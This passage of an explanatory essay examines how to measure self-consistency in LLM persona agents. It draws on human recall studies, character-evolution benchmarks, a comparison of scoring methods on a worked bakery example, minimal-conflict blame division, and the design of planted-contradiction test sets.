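People often misremember even serious events. *Consistency and precision of cancer reporting in a multiwave national panel survey* (Zajacova, Dowd and colleagues, 2010) examined American adults with cancer recorded in at least one of four survey rounds between 1999 and 2005. Of the 902 with enough answers to compare, 262 (29%) later said, or had a spouse say for them, that they had never had cancer. Among the 504 with two or more diagnosis dates, the dates differed by at least two years for half and by four or more for about a quarter.

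Part of the spread in dates comes from the question, because three of the rounds asked how long the person had had the condition, and a rounded answer could shift the year of diagnosis. Spouses gave many of the answers, but the analysis found no clear difference between their reports and people's reports about themselves.

The dates people report for happier events vary too. *Consistency in self-reported age at first sex and marriage among adolescents* (Materu, Todd and colleagues, 2025) used eight rounds of a Tanzanian survey that ran from 1994 to 2016. Among 920 people aged 15 to 24 who gave their age at first marriage more than once, 67.5% gave the same age each time, compared with only 21.1% of 4,527 people of all ages.

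*Influence of timing of sexual debut and first marriage on sexual behaviour*, an earlier analysis of four rounds from the same population, checked both whether people said they had married and the age they gave for it. Over 99% were consistent about whether they had ever married, but 36% of men and 31% of women gave inconsistent ages. A persona that moves its wedding by a year between two distant sessions therefore behaves like many real people, but one that forgets the marriage does not. The cancer results fit this pattern less well, because many people denied the event itself.

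These surveys were years apart, whereas a persona agent can usually reread what it said a minute ago, so interviews a few days apart are a stricter comparison. In *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, witnesses described an event immediately and again two or seven days later. Fewer than 1% of details were contradictory, although about a fifth of what they recalled the second time was new.

New details aren't contradictions. *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* gives the example of a witness who first describes a brown-haired man and weeks later describes a blond man in a black cardigan. At least one of the hair colours is wrong, but the cardigan may well be right. An evaluator who penalises new details would mark an agent down for answering more fully.

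People who judge others by their contradictions can also make serious mistakes. According to *Untested assumptions*, a review of credibility assessment in legal decisions, looking for contradictions was the most common rule of thumb among members of the Swedish Migration Board. Yet refugees who had never had to apply for asylum, and so had no reason to deceive anyone, also gave accounts that differed between interviews. The accounts differed more in peripheral details, in people with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and after longer delays. A simulated trauma survivor who never misplaced a detail would wrongly teach a trainee interviewer to expect perfect consistency.

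By this standard the bakery story is a fairly mild failure. Its dates are six years apart, and about a quarter of the people with repeated cancer dates were out by four years or more, so a real baker could tell the same story. People don't misremember marrying a man thirteen years after his death, so that contradiction should count for more. A follow-up question can help tell the two kinds of contradiction apart, because a person who has made a slip can usually work out what happened ("it must have been nine years, then").

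### Characters who are meant to change

Fictional characters can change over a story, so a model playing one can be wrong to keep giving the same answer. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asks models to play characters from novels and puts the same question to them at different points in the story. In one case, a former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks Harry Potter for help. In the reference answers, Harry refuses early in the series, hesitates in the middle and agrees near the end. A check that expects a fixed personality would mark these answers as inconsistent, but this benchmark gives a model a lower score if its Harry always refuses.

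The benchmark has 4,854 such questions about 87 characters. On the five novels in the main test, all six models scored highest when their prompt included an outline of how the character had changed so far, beating the next best kind of context by 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100. The comparison probably favours the outlines somewhat, because the same procedure produced both the outlines and the material behind the reference answers. One of the scores is a joint evaluation, in which the judge sees the answers from all the stages together and rates the direction and shape of the change.

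Other systems regulate how quickly a character can change. In *PHASE-Tree* (2026), a relationship can end after one decisive scene, but a core trait changes only if the evidence spans several episodes, includes some important events, and comes long enough after the last change to that trait. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps weak evidence in a hidden record until it justifies a change to the profile. For example, if an idle student resolves to work harder after a failure, a later scene of sustained effort confirms the change. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) notes that labels fixed at one point in a story add noise to an evaluation as the character develops, and it judges each reply by the material that precedes it.

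These systems let a character's values, moods and relationships develop, but that does not justify changing the character's birthplace. A character who grows more forgiving still had the same childhood, unless the story reveals that an earlier account of it was false.

The standard for fiction is therefore what the story has established by that point, including any lies and surprises its author planned. For simulation, the standard is what a real person could say in that situation, and how much a contradiction matters depends on what the researcher wants to learn. An impossible date for leaving a job hardly matters in a study of toothpaste preferences, but it ruins a study of how long people stay in their jobs.

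### Six scores for one transcript

Once an evaluator has set aside the excusable conflicts, there are still several ways to turn the rest into a number. Suppose an agent makes these ten claims in 2026, one per turn, and never corrects itself:

1. "I was born in 1980."
2. "I have a dog."
3. "I was thirty when I started at the bakery."
4. "I worked there fifteen years."
5. "My sister is a nurse."
6. "I grew up by the sea."
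7. "I drive a red van."
8. "I have two sons."
9. "I can't swim."
10. "I left the bakery in 2019."

The first column of the table shows the scores for this transcript. The second is for a version in which the agent makes the same claims but tells the whole bakery story in its first four turns. The third is for a version in which the agent keeps the original order and then adds forty claims that don't conflict with anything.

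| Score | Conflict at turn 10 | Conflict at turn 4 | Turn 10, then 40 more claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of pairs that are consistent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Whole transcript consistent (1 or 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of later turns that contradict the history | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Share of prefixes that are consistent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Number of minimal conflicts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims in the repair | 1 | 1 | 1 |

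The pairwise score rewards an agent for avoiding direct clashes, so it is perfect in all three cases.

A transcript passes whole-transcript consistency only if it contains no contradictions, so one contradiction counts the same as twenty. Passing also gets harder as an interview goes on. If each claim after the first has a 1% chance of completing a conflict, an agent has a 91% chance of making ten claims without a conflict, but only 61% for fifty and 37% for a hundred. Comparing agents on this score is therefore fair only if they made about the same number of claims.

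The third score is one minus the non-contradiction rate that Kim and colleagues use. It is 1/9 here, because one of the nine turns after the first contradicts the history, provided the judge flags only new conflicts. An agent can lower this score by adding harmless claims, even if the contradiction remains.

A prefix is the transcript up to some turn. Salla and colleagues measure the share of prefixes that are consistent, so an agent scores higher if it contradicts itself later. In the first case, nine of the ten prefixes are consistent, and in the second only three are. This measure makes sense if everything after the contradiction is unusable. But the agent made the same claims in both cases, and the interviewer probably determined their order. Adding forty harmless claims before the contradiction would raise the first score to 0.98, while adding them after it would lower that score to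 0.18.

Salla and colleagues also define contradiction density, the share of steps at which a consistent set of claims becomes inconsistent. Without repairs, this can happen only once in a transcript, because adding claims can't make an inconsistent set consistent. A transcript of ten claims would therefore score 0 or 0.1, however many separate contradictions it contained.

The last two scores ignore both order and harmless additions. They differ when one bad claim causes several conflicts. Suppose the agent also says, "I turned forty in 2014." This contradicts the birth year directly, so there are now two minimal conflicts, but the repair still removes only one claim, the birth year. That seems right, because the agent may have made only one mistake. If three unrelated stories each contained a conflict, the repair would remove three claims. To compare interviews of different lengths, an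 evaluator could divide the size of the repair by the number of claims, although filler would then dilute this score too.

Counting minimal conflicts also overcounts when an agent repeats itself. If the agent gives its birth year twice, as PICon's retest requires, each copy forms its own conflict with the other three bakery claims. The count rises from one to two without a new mistake, so the evaluator should merge repeated claims first.

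### Which claim is to blame?

The bakery claims in the ten-claim transcript conflict only once the leaving date is included, but the leaving date may not be the false claim. Adding "I turned forty in 2014" suggests that the first claim, a birth year of 1980, is false instead. A birth year of 1974 fits the added claim and, as shown earlier, the other three bakery claims, so changing only the birth year would make every claim in the transcript true.

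*Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets* (Hunter and Konieczny, 2008) gives a formula for dividing the blame among claims. A claim receives 1/|M| for each minimal conflict M that contains it, where |M| is the number of claims in M. In the original transcript, each of the four bakery claims receives 1/4 and the other six claims receive 0. After the claim about turning forty is added, it receives 1/2, the birth year receives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the other three bakery claims still receive 1/4 each. The shares add up to two, the number of minimal conflicts.

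They prove that this is a case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A claim's share is the average blame it receives when the claims are put in random order and each conflict is blamed on the claim that completes it. Each of the four bakery claims comes last among the four in a quarter of all orders, which gives the 1/4. Blaming the latest turn uses only the order in which the conversation happened.

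One can still argue for blaming the latest turn if the agent invented the bakery as it went along, because no fact settles which claim is false and the last reply could have avoided the conflict. But if the leaving date comes from the profile, the mistake is in an earlier reply. This difference matters in training. Abdulhai and colleagues reward an agent turn by turn, and a joint score used this way would penalize "I left in 2019" even when it was the only bakery claim the profile supported.

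Researchers have proposed many other measures of inconsistency. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) lists several, including the number of claims that belong to some minimal conflict and the number of ways to restore consistency by deleting as little as possible. Both are four for the ten-claim transcript, because deleting any one of the four bakery claims restores consistency.

By some measures, a conflict is also less serious when it involves more claims. In *On the Measure of Conflicts* (2010), Hunter and Konieczny explain one by Knight, which is the highest probability that every claim can have individually at the same time. For the bakery story, it is 3/4. Each of the four possible lives described earlier fits a different three of the four claims, so if each life has a probability of 1/4, each claim has a probability of 3/4. For two claims that directly contradict each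 other, the highest probability is only 1/2, so their conflict counts as more serious.

They argue for this treatment using the example of a lottery. Someone who believes that each individual ticket will lose, but also that one of them will win, has contradictory beliefs. The conflict is glaring with two or three tickets but almost disappears with a million.

The lottery is a poor model for a persona, though. It is reasonable to believe that a particular ticket will lose because that is very likely, though not certain, whereas an agent that gives its year of birth isn't estimating a probability. Discounting large conflicts would also make joint contradictions count for less by definition. The evaluator's confidence that a conflict is real does fall with size, because four claims leave more room for rounding, misreading and doubtful background assumptions than two. It would be better to check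 large conflicts more carefully and then count them in full.

### What a consistent transcript doesn't show

An agent can pass every one of these checks without having a fixed life story. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a guessing game. A model secretly picks one of ten numbers or things and answers yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copy the conversation into a separate branch and ask there which item the model picked, so that the question doesn't affect the main game. If the model switches from the Arctic bear to the panda, and all its answers so far are true of both, a reader of the main conversation will see nothing wrong. The researchers call this implicit inconsistency.

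GPT-4o changed its number after 43% of turns and its item after 23%. It changed its choice at least once in every game, but the judge found no contradictions in its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number after every turn, again without a contradiction. Both models are old. They probably changed their choices because nothing in the conversation recorded them. Luo and colleagues found that models kept to their choice when they could read it.

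The two kinds of consistency can also improve separately. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its hidden answer steady, which reduced its changes from 37% of turns to 14%, yet every game still contained a contradiction. A different training objective cut the share of games with contradictions to 14% but left the changes at 32%. (The paper's formula for contradictions counts games without any, but its text and tables treat lower figures as better, as here.)

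The paper's formal definition of a contradiction is pairwise, so it misses answers that conflict only when taken together. Suppose the list contains 20, 45, 62 and seven odd numbers below 40 that aren't multiples of five. In three answers, the model says its number is even, above 40 and a multiple of five. The first two answers fit 62, the first and third fit 20, and the second and third fit 45, but no number on the list fits all three. A model that keeps changing its hidden number could easily produce such a joint contradiction.

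The branching method would work for personas too. After each answer about the bakery, the evaluator could open a branch and ask when the agent left. If the branches give 2019, 2023 and 2025 while the main transcript remains consistent, the agent has no fixed date for leaving, and the next question may force a contradiction. Storing each invented fact where the agent can read it should help, for the same reason it helped in the guessing game.

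An agent also has to use the facts it stores. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four models on 816 puzzles about schedules, seating plans and similar arrangements, adding requirements at each turn. The system kept a list of the requirements so far, and the model had to return a complete arrangement. Kawada calls it a contradiction when the requirements on the list can't all be met, and drift when they can but the model's arrangement breaks one of them. For example, it is drift when a system has noted that Bob can't work on Tuesday and then schedules him for Tuesday.

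A solver checked both, and the model got up to two more attempts with feedback. Drift accounted for 98–100% of the remaining errors. For gpt-oss-120b, 2,115 were drift and two were contradictions. Its accuracy fell from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth.

Contradictions were nearly absent in large part because Kawada generated the puzzles so that the requirements could always be met. The list could become impossible to satisfy only if something went wrong in recording them. In a persona interview, each reply is also a claim, so once the evaluator adds it to the list, a reply that breaks the list is an ordinary contradiction. This is a reason to check what the agent says as well as what its memory contains.

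Some drift produces no factual conflict. A depressed patient can become cheerful without changing any dates, and a joint check of facts won't detect the change.

### Measuring detection by the size of the conflict

To find out how well a check detects joint contradictions, an evaluator needs transcripts in which the number of conflicting claims is known. The same mistake can be planted at three sizes:

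| Size | Planted claims |
|---:|---|
| 2 | "I worked at the bakery from 2010 to 2025." "I left in 2019." |
| 3 | "I started at the bakery in 2010." "I worked there fifteen years." "I left in 2019." |
| 4 | "I was born in 1980." "I was thirty when I started at the bakery." "I worked there fifteen years." "I left in 2019." |

In each row, the earlier claims imply a departure in about 2025, and the last claim is six years off. If a judge does worse on the third row than on the first, the subject and the size of the error can't be the reason. The evaluator should keep the transcripts equally long and vary where the planted claims appear. Otherwise, conflicts that involve more claims might be harder only because they are more spread out. Other sets should use either/or claims and circular comparisons, so that the test doesn't measure arithmetic alone.

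Every transcript with a planted contradiction needs a matching version without one, like the bakery story suggested earlier in which the agent leaves in 2025. Keeping the edits this small prevents the judge from recognising contradictions by their style, as the whole-dialogue classifier did in Nie and colleagues' experiment. Other controls should contain a house move, a correction, or a lie that the profile provides for, because a check that flags these is measuring change rather than contradiction.

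A solver can confirm that each transcript is consistent or contradictory as intended. Kawada adds new requirements to a puzzle only if the solver finds that they are consistent with all the earlier ones, and the same procedure would produce the consistent twins. For a planted transcript, the solver should find that the planted claims cannot all be true together and that removing any one of them makes the whole transcript consistent. These two results guarantee that the transcript has exactly one minimal conflict, of the intended size, because any other minimal conflict would lack at least one planted claim and would remain when that claim was removed.

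The evaluator should report recall separately for each size, next to the false alarm rate on the matching controls. Suppose a judge finds 90% of the two-claim conflicts, 60% of the three-claim ones and 40% of the four-claim ones. Reporting only the 63% average would hide the decline, and a test set made up mostly of pairs would give an even higher average. With 100 planted transcripts of each size, a recall of 80% is uncertain by about eight points either way, so detecting small differences between sizes would take more transcripts. The evaluator should also run a pairwise check on the same transcripts for comparison. It should find nothing in the second and third rows, except through chance false alarms.

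It also matters whether the judge names the right claims, because it can flag the right transcript for the wrong reason. Planted conflicts can't show how often agents produce contradictions of each size, so the count of real interviews suggested earlier would still be necessary.
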